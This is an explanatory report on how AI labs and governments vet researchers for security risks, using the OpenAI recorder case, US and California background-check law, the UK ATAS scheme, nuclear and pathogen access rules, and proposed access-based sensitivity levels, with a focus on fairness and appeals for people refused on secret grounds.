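# Secret Security Vetting of AI Researchers: Fairness, Appeals and the Correction of Mistakes

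## Why AI labs vet researchers, and why the grounds are kept secret

Vetting means checking whether an organisation can trust a person with sensitive access, before or during employment. Governments have long vetted the people who handle state secrets. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems now vet their staff too, because foreign states and competitors want their research and because employees can often get to material that hackers can't. An adverse finding is a conclusion that a person should not get access, or should lose it. The person may never learn the reasons or evidence behind the finding. These are called secret grounds when the decision-maker withholds them from the person concerned, and they make it hard for anyone outside to judge whether a refusal was right.

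### The recorder at OpenAI

On 13 October 2026 US prosecutors made public a charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. The US Department of Justice alleges in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) that he hid an audio recorder in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it on about 30 September, concealed in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Camera footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to take part in meetings there.

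Prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. OpenAI dismissed him, and according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the company had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), source code or customer data. He entered no plea at his first court appearance. He has not been convicted, and the law presumes him innocent.

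So far, the suspicion that the Saudi engineer was spying for a state has held up less well than the charge itself. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered him held without bail as a flight risk on 19 October, after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bond. Five weeks later Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

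Alfozan's defence wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he had stolen trade secrets or worked as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that this wrongly assumed the investigation was finished. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, describes both filings. On 25 November the government asked the court to take him back into custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) gave the hearing date as 3 December. The motion refers to dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

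A bail ruling depends on whether a defendant will come back to court, so Tse's remark leaves the question of guilt open. It does show that proving a man recorded meetings is different from proving he did it for a foreign government. The same distinction matters in the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer and Chinese national whom a federal jury found guilty of stealing AI trade secrets. In June 2026 the trial judge refused him an acquittal or a new trial, but put off ruling on whether the government had proved that he meant to benefit the Chinese state, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Insiders do steal from AI companies, but vetting for foreign ties rests on the harder claim, that a person would act for a foreign government, and the vetter has to judge it before the person has done anything.

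### What the labs do now

OpenAI discovered the recorder more than a year after it hired Alfozan, and used its own AI models to trace the device to him. Labs therefore watch people after hiring them as well as screening them beforehand. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that monitor its staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

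Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. In a securities filing before its stock-market listing, it wrote that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and warned that state-backed actors might put pressure on staff after they join. Documents can settle whether an applicant is using a false identity, but judging whether an honest employee might later give way to pressure requires a prediction. A person with family in an authoritarian country can be exposed to such pressure without having done anything wrong. Anthropic's phrase "strict personnel vetting" covers both risks without specifying who decides or whether a refused applicant is told the reason.

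### What the government offers, and what it may demand

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in military and intelligence work, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). Section 4(c) gave the heads of several departments and agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI. These officials included the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, holding joint exercises in attacking AI systems, improving data centre security and "assisting with personnel vetting".

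Those last four words are all the memorandum contains on the subject. An agency could assist by training a lab's investigators, running names through its databases, or delivering a verdict on each applicant, and these would have very different consequences for the applicant. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary, which is true for companies, but the memorandum's section 4(c) does not provide for the people vetted to consent or be told the outcome. Section 7(c) rules out any enforceable right arising from the memorandum, so a researcher who lost a job after such help would need another legal basis for a claim.

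The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was engaging heavily with frontier AI companies (Defense One, 2026). He was talking about access to models, and it is not clear from his remark whether any lab has accepted help with vetting. Minimum standards for internal controls are also due by 31 January 2027 under a White House accord with AI companies. The term "internal controls" could cover staff vetting but does not specify it.

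The NSA is considering a much firmer measure and may require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, Reuters reported on 6 December 2026 in a story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. The story relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said that the NSA asked Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to suspend their use of AI in cryptography research, that all three did so, and that the agency has shown its draft rules to companies. The worry behind the rules is that AI will find flaws in the encryption that protects the internet. According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), Axios reported that the labs had told the NSA they could plausibly break encryption.

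Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements, which agency would police them, how widely they would apply or how the NSA would enforce a clearance rule. The government often requires security clearances for private employees doing sensitive government work, but has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has defended the government's right to decide who sees what in code-breaking research. The security expert Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies would continue the same research.

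The effect on staff who are not American could be immediate. The labs would have to seek exemptions for them or reserve key research for US staff. One of the sources told Reuters that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, and that they would then lose the right to read it. They would lose access without any finding against them.

The two measures also differ in who makes the decision. Section 4(c) still lets the lab decide whom to employ, perhaps after receiving a government opinion, while a clearance rule gives that decision to the government and requires the lab to comply.

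### How a vetting decision runs

Whoever is in charge, the work falls into five stages.

1. Collection. The vetter gathers application forms, references, interviews, travel and financial records and, where a government takes part, intelligence reports.
2. Assessment. An analyst turns the material into an opinion about risk. A brother in a foreign ministry is a fact; that the ministry could use him to put pressure on the applicant is an assessment.
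3. Adjudication. An official weighs the collected information and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
4. The access decision. The employer acts on the result: it makes or withdraws an offer, moves the person to other work, or cuts off particular systems.
5. Review. Someone looks at the decision again, because the person appeals, because new facts arrive or because a set period has run out.

Different mistakes can occur at each stage of vetting. When collecting information, vetters can pick up records about someone else with the same name. When assessing it, they can mistake an ordinary friendship for recruitment. When adjudicating the case, they can apply a sound rule too harshly. The person being vetted is often best placed to correct the first two kinds of mistake, since nobody else knows as much about the namesake or the friendship. But they can do so only after learning what the vetter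 believes.

When a lab vets researchers alone, it holds the file from start to finish. Under some proposals, the government would keep the evidence and send the lab only a recommendation. The lab would then have to decide whether to grant access based on an assessment it could not read.

### The reasons for secrecy, and which of them a company has

Governments' strongest argument for secrecy is that it protects sources and methods. An intelligence report can reveal where it came from. If a finding repeats a dinner conversation among three people, the one under investigation knows that one of the other two talked or that the room was bugged. The source may go to prison, or worse, and the agency loses any further reports from that source. A lab has no agents abroad to protect, but it does have detection methods, such as rules that flag unusual downloads, and an employee who knows the rules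 can stay under the threshold. That is a good reason to keep quiet about how the monitoring works, but a much weaker reason to withhold what the company thinks the employee did.

Investigators also need to avoid warning a suspect, and this applies to companies almost as much as to governments. OpenAI found the recorder on about 30 September, and the FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October. The Jerusalem Post reported that the charging document contains a video still, dated 5 October, of a man looking behind the television. The authorities identify him as Alfozan. If the company had confronted its suspect on the day it found the recorder, it would probably not have obtained that footage. But the complaint was public by 13 October. This reason for secrecy is temporary, and a vetter who has closed an inquiry, or never opened one, cannot rely on it.

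Companies, too, must keep their promises to informants. A colleague may report a worry, or a former manager may speak frankly on condition that the applicant never finds out. The company can usually keep the promise by leaving out the informant's name, but in a research team of four, the details of an incident may identify the person who saw it.

Protecting information from other states is a reason for secrecy that only governments have. Intelligence services share reports on the understanding that the recipient will not pass them on without permission, and a service that breaks this understanding can expect to receive less. A lab has no part in these exchanges unless a government gives it foreign material or a conclusion based on it.

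A lab that vets researchers on its own therefore has a fairly modest case for secrecy. It can justify hiding its monitoring methods, keeping quiet during a live investigation and withholding informants' names. It may also stay silent for fear of a lawsuit, but that is not a security reason. When a government agency shares intelligence with the lab, the agency's restrictions still apply, so an innocent applicant is least likely to see the kind of evidence most likely to expose a real spy.

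### Two errors

Vetting can fail by admitting a spy or by refusing an innocent person. The second error is a false positive, an adverse finding about someone who is not a risk. Because real spies are rare, even an accurate check produces many false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 applicants work for a foreign service, and that the check catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. It will flag nine spies and about 200 innocent people, so about 96 per cent of refusals will be mistakes. Even if the false-positive rate falls to 0.2 per cent, the check will still flag about 20 innocent people and nine spies. When real risks are this rare, the share of adverse findings that are correct depends heavily on the false-positive rate. That share is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of applicants who are real risks, *s* is the share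 of those whom the check catches, and *f* is the share of the other applicants whom it wrongly flags.

Defenders of strict vetting can argue that it is justified because one thief with a copy of a leading model's weights might do more damage than 200 unfair refusals. This argument has force where the vetter can only choose how suspicious to be, since a stricter threshold stops more thieves but also turns away more innocent applicants. Better evidence can reduce both errors, and an applicant's answer to the suspicions is evidence. Asking for an answer carries a risk, because a real spy will also answer and may learn from the questions what the vetter knows. That risk depends on how much of the case the vetter has to reveal.

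Vetters are also more likely to find out that they admitted a spy than that they refused an honest researcher. A spy may eventually leave evidence, such as a hidden recorder. A refused researcher goes to work elsewhere, and the vetter sees nothing afterwards to show that the refusal was wrong. Officials who hear only about the spies they missed will tend to grow stricter, regardless of how many honest researchers they refuse. An appeal is one of the few ways to discover a wrongful refusal.

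### Six tests of fairness

The criminal court has given Alfozan much that a refused job applicant may lack, and his case helps illustrate what each test requires. A prosecution threatens his liberty, so it rightly demands more than a hiring decision does, though the elements are the same.

- Notice: the person learns that there is an adverse finding. Alfozan knows the charge. An applicant who receives a form letter may not even know that security played a part.
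- Reasons: the person learns the grounds in enough detail to dispute them. "Foreign ties" is too vague to answer; a named contact and a date are not.
- A chance to answer: the person can reply before the decision becomes final, or at least soon afterwards. Alfozan's lawyer challenged the theory of espionage within weeks.
- An independent decision-maker: someone other than the investigator weighs the case. Prosecutors opposed release, and a judge granted it.
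- Later correction: a wrong decision can change, and the change reaches everyone who relied on it. Tse revised his own order after five weeks. A lab that has filled the post, or passed its suspicion on to another lab, has more to undo.
- Equal treatment of groups: people of different national origin or race who present the same risk get the same result.

An open procedure tells the person the finding and its grounds and lets them answer before it becomes final, so by definition it meets the tests of notice, reasons and answer. It can still fail the test of independence, and it can fail the test of equal treatment by applying a biased rule. Equal treatment is the only test that one person's file is not enough to judge. Judging it requires figures on how many people in each group the vetter checked, how many it refused and how many of those refusals were mistakes, and a refused applicant has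 no way to collect them.

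## Deciding who holds the assessment: the lab or the government

A lab can vet a researcher by buying a report from a screening firm, taking a recommendation from a government agency, requiring a security clearance, or running its own check under a regulator's rules. The choice determines who sees the evidence, who makes the decision, what a refused researcher will learn, and whom they can challenge.

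| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who decides | What the person learns | Whom the person can challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report from a screening firm | The firm and the lab | The lab | The contents of the report, before a refusal | The firm, about accuracy |
| Government recommendation | The agency | The lab, without the evidence | Nothing, unless the agency or lab chooses to tell them | Nobody obvious |
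| Security clearance | The government | The government | Usually written reasons | The government |
| Company check under a regulator's rules | The company | The company | The grounds for refusal | A reviewer inside the company |

### A report from a screening firm

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), a 1970 federal law, covers the background reports that employers buy as well as credit files. It applies when the report comes from a "consumer reporting agency". The U.S. Code defines this as anyone who, for fees or dues or as a non-profit cooperative, regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. Firms that screen job applicants count, according to *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, a 2011 Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report. The Act also covers reports used for decisions about promotion, reassignment and retention,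 so a lab has to follow it when it buys a report on an engineer moving to a team with access to model weights.

If a lab pays a firm to look into an applicant's foreign ties, the U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* sets out what the lab must do before refusing the applicant. Other parts of the Fair Credit Reporting Act cover what happens after a refusal.

1. Consent. The lab tells the applicant in writing that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains nothing else. The applicant has to agree in writing.
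2. Certification. The lab certifies to the firm that it has done this, and that it will not use the report to break equal-opportunity law.
3. Copy before refusal. If the lab means to refuse the applicant even partly because of the report, it must first hand over a copy and a written description of the applicant's rights. The section sets no waiting time. Employers often allow five business days, according to CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce.
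4. Notice of refusal. The lab tells the applicant that the report contributed to the decision and names the firm. It also explains that the firm did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it.
5. Dispute. The applicant can tell the firm that something is wrong or missing, and the firm must look into it, normally within 30 days.

An applicant who goes through these steps sees the evidence but may never learn how the lab reasoned from it. The applicant can get the firm to correct a factual error, such as a recorded trip to Shenzhen that someone else took. But if the trip was real and the lab drew an unreasonable conclusion from it, the firm has nothing to correct, and the FCRA does not require the lab to explain or reconsider its decision. The lab also does not have to keep the job open while the firm checks its facts.

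Most of the leading American labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) adds duties. The federal Act has a special category for reports based on interviews with people who know the applicant. California's equivalent is much wider. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.2* includes information about character, reputation or way of life that a firm obtains "through any means", so a report on foreign ties that an investigator compiled entirely from the internet would qualify.

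Under ICRAA, the lab's notice must name the firm and describe the nature and scope of the inquiry. The lab must also give the applicant a form with a box to tick for a copy of the report. If the applicant ticks it, the lab must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, according to the text on FindLaw. The federal Act requires a copy only when the employer is about to refuse someone. *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that Californians can see the report even if they get the job.

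Mistakes are expensive for the employer. Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) gives the penalty as the person's actual losses or, except in class actions, $10,000, whichever is greater. Courts can add legal costs, and punitive damages if the employer was grossly negligent or broke the law on purpose. Applicants cannot sign these rights away. In 2018 the California Supreme Court rejected an argument that ICRAA was too vague to apply to employment background checks.

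When a person asks to inspect the firm's file, both laws let the firm withhold the names of sources it used only for that report. California makes an exception for public records and for databases that anyone can buy, according to Justia's *2009 California Civil Code* (2009). A former colleague who spoke to the investigator can therefore stay anonymous, at least in law.

### When the lab does the work itself

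Almost all of these duties apply only if the lab uses an outside firm. The FCRA does not cover an employer that makes its own inquiries for its own use. ICRAA expressly leaves existing law unchanged for background investigations that an employer carries out without an agency, except for one provision about public records.

That provision covers records of arrests, indictments, convictions, civil court cases, tax liens and unpaid judgments. A lab that looks these up must give the person a copy within seven days, unless the person has ticked a box to waive it. If the lab rejects the person because of the record, it must supply the copy despite the waiver. Under the text on FindLaw, a lab investigating suspected misconduct can withhold the copy until the investigation ends. Seyfarth also reads the law as covering an employer's own inquiries only when they involve these records.

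A lab analyst could list an applicant's co-authors, relatives and conference trips, write an assessment of the list and recommend refusal. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) would not require the lab to show the applicant any of this, because the list contains none of the records the act covers. California's general privacy law does let job applicants ask large companies for the personal information they hold about them, with exceptions, but an applicant has to suspect that there is something worth asking for.

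The former intelligence officers at OpenAI and Anthropic can presumably investigate applicants in-house. A start-up with 30 employees would have to hire an outside firm, and its applicants would have the right to a copy of the report. So an applicant's rights depend on whether the investigator works for the lab or for an outside firm, which does not affect how likely the investigator is to make a mistake or how much harm a mistake would do.

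### The exception for suspected misconduct

Congress has already had to deal with employers who wanted to investigate someone without warning them. In the Vail letter, a 1999 opinion letter, FTC staff treated outside investigators of workplace misconduct as consumer reporting agencies. A company hiring a law firm to investigate a harassment complaint would have needed the accused person's consent first, and would have had to show them the report before punishing them. SHRM, the human resources association, recorded the objections that disclosure tipped off wrongdoers, could put witnesses at risk and might stop colleagues from coming forward.

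Congress responded in 2003 with an exception, now section 1681a(y) of title 15. It covers reports to an employer about suspected job-related misconduct, or about compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. The investigation must not be about the person's credit, and the report can go only to the employer, its agents, public authorities and a few others. An employer that meets these conditions can obtain the report without the person's consent and act on it without first giving them a copy. If it acts against the person because of the report, it must then give them a summary of the report's "nature and substance", but need not name sources consulted only for the report.

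The Act does not specify how much detail the summary must contain, as the employment law firm Littler pointed out. A conscientious lab might write that an investigator found undeclared payments from a named university between two dates, while a less scrupulous one might write only "undisclosed foreign affiliation".

ICRAA has a similar but narrower exception. California employers don't have to give notice, get consent or provide a copy when they commission a report because they suspect the person of wrongdoing or misconduct. If OpenAI had hired an outside investigator after finding the recorder in its conference room, neither law would have required it to warn Alfozan. If it had then dismissed him because of the report, federal law would have entitled him to a summary.

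### A recommendation from the government

In July 2026 Khawam and Schnabel proposed a different arrangement in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Shortly before, on 12 June, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone, including its own foreign staff, until the department lifted the controls on 30 June.

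Khawam and Schnabel want to prevent a general ban on foreign researchers. They cite an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad. They argue that labs could keep these people by vetting them according to their access, contacts and conduct, and that the government could help, as the June memorandum NSPM-11 envisages. Sensitive counterintelligence information could "remain with the government, with the labs receiving recommendations regarding access". They also suggest that Congress override the procedural parts of ICRAA and similar state laws for defined sensitive roles, but otherwise leave those laws alone.

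This would be a government-held assessment, since the government would keep the evidence. Khawam and Schnabel see it as a way to reduce friction with state law. It would reduce friction for the lab, but much of that friction is the applicant's right to see the report. Their article does not explain what a researcher with a bad recommendation would learn or where they could appeal.

Congress might not need to override the FCRA or ICRAA, because neither seems to cover a government agency that advises labs free of charge. Under both laws, a reporting agency has to work for fees or dues, although the FCRA also covers non-profit cooperatives. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller tells employers that asking a law enforcement agency about someone's criminal history falls outside the FCRA. If the same reasoning covers an intelligence agency, these laws would not give the researcher a right to consent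 to the assessment, see a copy or dispute its contents. The answer could change if labs pooled their suspicions about staff and each used the shared information. FTC staff have treated lenders' exchanges of borrower information as reporting agencies, even though no money changes hands.

The lab is free in principle to reject a recommendation, but a head of security who hires someone against a government warning has to justify the decision without having seen the evidence, and will be blamed if the warning turns out to be right. If the lab refuses the applicant, it loses one researcher, and probably nobody will ever ask about it. Most labs would therefore treat the recommendation as an order. If a refused applicant complained, the lab would say it had no evidence to discuss, and the agency could say it had only given advice. A formal veto has at least one advantage over this arrangement, because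 somebody has to take responsibility for the refusal.

#### The British approval scheme

The UK government holds assessments on a large scale through its Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). Students and researchers of certain nationalities need approval from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office before they can work in fields with possible uses in advanced weapons. These fields can include AI. The university receives the outcome. The University of St Andrews, for example, will not make a formal offer until the check is complete, and the applicant needs the offer to apply for a visa.

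The minister Seema Malhotra told MPs in a debate that applications rose from about 17,000 in 2017 to about 35,000 in 2025, and that the office handled about 98 per cent within 30 working days (Parallel Parliament, *Westminster Hall*, 2026). Parallel Parliament's *Academic Technology Approval Scheme* (2025) records 33,945 applications from 1 January to 13 November 2025, of which 670 took longer than 30 working days.

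Neither minister gave the number of refusals. When an MP asked how many Chinese applicants the office had approved and refused each year, the government declined to give figures for any country, citing national security, as Parallel Parliament records. A member of the public had earlier asked for a breakdown of refused student applications. In ICO's *Foreign and Commonwealth Office* (2011), the UK's information regulator ruled that the office could withhold it for the same reason, and a tribunal dismissed an appeal. The public can therefore judge whether the scheme is fast, but has much less information for judging whether the refusals are correct or fall too heavily on one nationality.

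Wendy Chamberlain, the MP who opened the January debate, described the difficulty of reaching the people who held one applicant's file. A Syrian academic at St Andrews was waiting for a routine visa renewal when his father died. Officials told him that if he went home, he would have to restart both the visa and security applications. Chamberlain's staff found only one email address, which served applicants, universities and MPs alike. When they rang the Foreign Office helpline, the person who answered did not know what the scheme was or whether the office ran it. Home Office visa officials needed the result but could not see how the check was going.

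He missed the funeral. He later received his approval, and Malhotra said that the right team had finished the check in about 14 days once it knew of the case. By the scheme's own standard his application succeeded, yet even his MP could not find out where the check had got to. Someone wrongly refused would have a harder task with the same office, because they would have to persuade an official to reopen the evidence.

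The scheme's privacy notice, which the FCDO updated on 10 March 2026, covers applicants' rights over their data and how to complain. This may help someone whose form contains a wrong date of birth, but it is an indirect way to contest an official's opinion that a research project could help a foreign army.

#### The FBI check for dangerous pathogens

American laboratories work under a comparable system when they handle "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous, such as anthrax and the Ebola virus. Under 42 CFR part 73, a laboratory cannot give anyone access to these agents until the FBI has carried out a security risk assessment and the Department of Health and Human Services has approved the person. The Department of Agriculture runs a parallel system for agents that threaten animals and plants.

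Some matters of record automatically bar a person from access. They include a conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, and citizenship of a country that the US lists as a state sponsor of terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident. The FBI also reports whether a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects the person of involvement in terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. If suspicion is the only ground, the department can refuse, limit or allow access.

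A refused person can appeal to the department in writing within 180 days, and has to state the facts the appeal relies on. Someone the FBI has confused with a convicted namesake can send fingerprints and court papers. Appealing is harder for someone suspected of working for a foreign power, because the law allows the department to consider material the appellant does not see. They might have to guess which friendship or payment to explain.

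This is still better for the researcher than a secret recommendation to an employer. The department that refuses access has made a formal decision, has the evidence or can obtain it, and must consider an appeal. If the government is going to advise AI labs on individuals, it could copy these features without revealing any sources.

### A security clearance

People cannot apply for a US security clearance on their own. They need a sponsor, either a government agency or a company that does government work and is cleared to handle secrets, and the sponsor must show that the job requires access to classified information. Most of what AI labs want to protect, including their model weights, is private property and not classified. A lab with no classified contract would have no ordinary way to sponsor its staff, so a clearance rule of the kind the NSA is considering for cryptography would probably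 need a new route for sponsorship.

In a security clearance process, the government collects the evidence, assesses it and decides. American applicants whom it intends to refuse usually receive written reasons and can ask for a hearing. A clearance can therefore leave the researcher better informed than a recommendation to the lab would, even though the lab could in theory ignore the recommendation. The weakness of the clearance process is that it depends on an employer's sponsorship. If the employer withdraws the job offer while the case is pending, the case generally ends and the applicant loses the chance to clear their name.

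The choice between the lab and the government does not arise for most foreign nationals, because a 1995 executive order restricts clearances to US citizens. Permanent residents do not qualify, however long they have lived in the country. The practical reasons are that investigators struggle to check a life spent abroad and that a foreign government can put legal pressure on its own citizens.

The same order allows a limited exception for non-citizens with special expertise. An agency can give them access to classified information for a particular project if it has compelling reasons. They cannot see anything more secret than the United States would release to their own country, and investigators must be able to examine the previous ten years of their life. A British cryptographer might meet these conditions, but even a trustworthy Chinese cryptographer who left Beijing four years ago almost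 certainly would not.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the legal research organisation LawAI on how the government could recruit AI experts in an emergency, found that the citizenship rule for clearances would exclude a significant portion of the AI experts working in America. Even citizens typically wait several months for a Secret clearance, and between six months and more than a year for a Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence. The 70 per cent figure that Khawam and Schnabel cite includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so it does not measure how many researchers the rule would exclude. The rule would still exclude a large number, and none of them would have an adverse finding to appeal against.

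### A company decision under a regulator's rules

In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not as a private business decision. The government can take on that responsibility without deciding each person's case itself, as it has done for decades at nuclear power plants.

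The company that runs an American nuclear plant decides who can enter the plant's protected areas without an escort, following a procedure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets in 10 CFR 73.56. This describes the rule as it stood in 2025. The commission has been revising its regulations since an executive order of May 2025, so details may have changed.

The applicant consents to the investigation and discloses their personal history. The company verifies their identity, employment and credit history, asks people who know them about their character, and obtains an FBI criminal record check. A psychological assessment follows. The applicant has the right to review the information the company has collected and to correct anything wrong or incomplete. After the company grants access, supervisors and colleagues watch for worrying changes in behaviour.

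If the company refuses access, or withdraws it because of an adverse finding, it must tell the person why. The person can supply more information and ask for a review by impartial managers independent of the original decision, but must stay outside the protected area until the review ends. Appealing therefore gives a dangerous worker no extra time inside the plant, though an honest one may lose some weeks of work. If an employer can suspend access during an appeal, the risk of giving a spy more time is no reason to refuse appeals.

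The procedure has an obvious weakness, since the reviewers work for the company that made the decision. The company may also worry more about admitting a saboteur, which could bring in the regulator, than about losing a competent welder. An outside reviewer would be more convincing. Even so, the company has the evidence and makes the decision, so it can answer the person's questions and reverse the decision if the person's own answers are good.

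Copying the procedure for AI would be harder than it looks, because nuclear vetting relies mainly on records, references and behaviour, which a company can gather for itself. A lab that fears foreign intelligence services may need information that only a government has. That information could be combined with the lab's own vetting if an agency either gave the lab grounds that the lab was free to disclose or told it plainly that the agency had none to offer. The lab would then investigate, put its concerns to the researcher and decide. The coming minimum standards for labs' internal controls would be a natural place for such a rule.

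### Should a candidate see a counterintelligence assessment?

Tom Lyons spent his career at the CIA and co-founded the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (April 2026), he asked Congress to give companies, especially technology companies, federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. He also asked Congress to override state laws such as ICRAA. He said ICRAA effectively prevents companies from making these checks, because a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate".

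He did not develop the point, but there is a serious argument for it. As Lyons said elsewhere in the testimony, a company hiring an engineer cannot know whether that person draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Suppose the company pays a specialist firm to find out. Under ICRAA, every applicant who ticks the box to request a copy gets the firm's report, including those who pass. An agent who passed would learn which of their contacts the firm had found and which it had missed, and would then start work at the lab. Their handlers could use the report to prepare the next applicant.

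ICRAA allows the check but requires notice, consent and a copy of the report. Few of its rules apply to a check that a company carries out with its own staff. Lyons's complaint is fair for companies that cannot afford an intelligence team, but weaker for the largest labs.

Overriding ICRAA would also do less than Lyons seems to expect. The FCRA would still require the employer to give candidates a copy of the report before refusing them because of it, so only those who passed would lose their copy. To keep assessments from refused candidates as well, Congress would have to amend the FCRA or write an exemption from it into the new authority Lyons wants.

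How far the existing exception for misconduct meets his concern depends on whom the company is checking. In his example of the second salary, suppose the engineer already works at the lab, which has a written rule that staff must declare outside income. Federal law lets the lab hire an investigator to check compliance with that rule without telling the engineer, and the lab has to provide only a summary if it takes action. California requires a suspicion of wrongdoing first, so the lab could investigate secretly after a tip about the payments but not as part of a routine annual check.

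Job applicants, by contrast, have usually done nothing to arouse suspicion and have not yet had the chance to break the lab's policies. Treating their screening as an investigation of compliance with export-control law, which restricts the technology a lab can share with foreign nationals, would stretch the federal wording and would not help the lab under ICRAA. Lyons is therefore right that the exception does not apply to the routine screening of applicants by an outside firm in California, and that the law requires a full copy.

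There is still a case for telling candidates something, and the best evidence for it is in Lyons's own testimony. He told the senators that researchers recruited through Chinese talent programmes frequently do not know that the sponsoring organisation works for the Chinese government. They receive a conference invitation or an offer of a visiting post from a body that looks legitimate. An investigator who correctly identified the organisation's link to the government could easily misjudge the researcher. A researcher who was told about the concern could produce the invitation, explain what they did at the conference or in the post, and show whether anyone paid them.

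Secrecy harms security in these cases too. If a lab quietly refuses an unwitting recruit, that person stays in touch with the organisation, doesn't know anything is wrong, and can still take a job at another lab. Lyons wants researchers under pressure from Beijing to have a protected way to come forward. They are more likely to come forward if someone tells them what the problem is.

The federal government accepts some disclosure when it hires its own staff. An agency that proposes to reject someone as unsuitable because of a credit report must give them the report, according to guidance from CHCOC, the council of the government's chief human capital officers. The FCRA allows an agency to delay this in a national security investigation, but the head of the agency, or a senior security official acting for them, must first find in writing that disclosure would cause a specific harm, such as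 endangering someone's life or compromising classified information. When the investigation ends or the danger passes, the agency must notify the person and supply a copy with any classified parts removed. Although these rules apply to reports that an agency buys and not to its own intelligence, they give an agency protecting state secrets less freedom than Lyons wants for a private company.

Congress could meet most of his concern by extending the summary rule to counterintelligence checks on applicants for the most sensitive posts. Applicants who passed would get no report, so they wouldn't learn what the firm had missed. Those facing refusal would get a summary without the sources. It would also matter a great deal to require the summary before the employer acts. The existing rule requires it only afterwards, when the job may have gone to someone else, and an applicant who could explain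 the payments needs to see it before then.

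## Choosing which posts to vet and what to look for

A rule for the most sensitive posts needs a way to identify them. Job titles are a poor guide, since a junior engineer who maintains servers may be able to copy a model's weights while a senior policy adviser can't. The usual method is to grade each post by the harm someone could do with its access, and to vet people in the higher grades more thoroughly. The vetter then needs criteria for judging the person, and some idea of how often the checks give the wrong result.

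### Grading posts by access

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts every post at an AI lab into one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below. The standard is a preliminary draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI labs, government specialists and data centre companies. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND for protection that could plausibly defeat the highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

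| Level | What the level adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A background questionnaire, a standard confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | A duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the person and with referees, notice of travel, and a second person's approval for critical operations |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people with custody of model weights, restrictions after they leave, and intensive monitoring |

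The lab would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at SenL-5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs.

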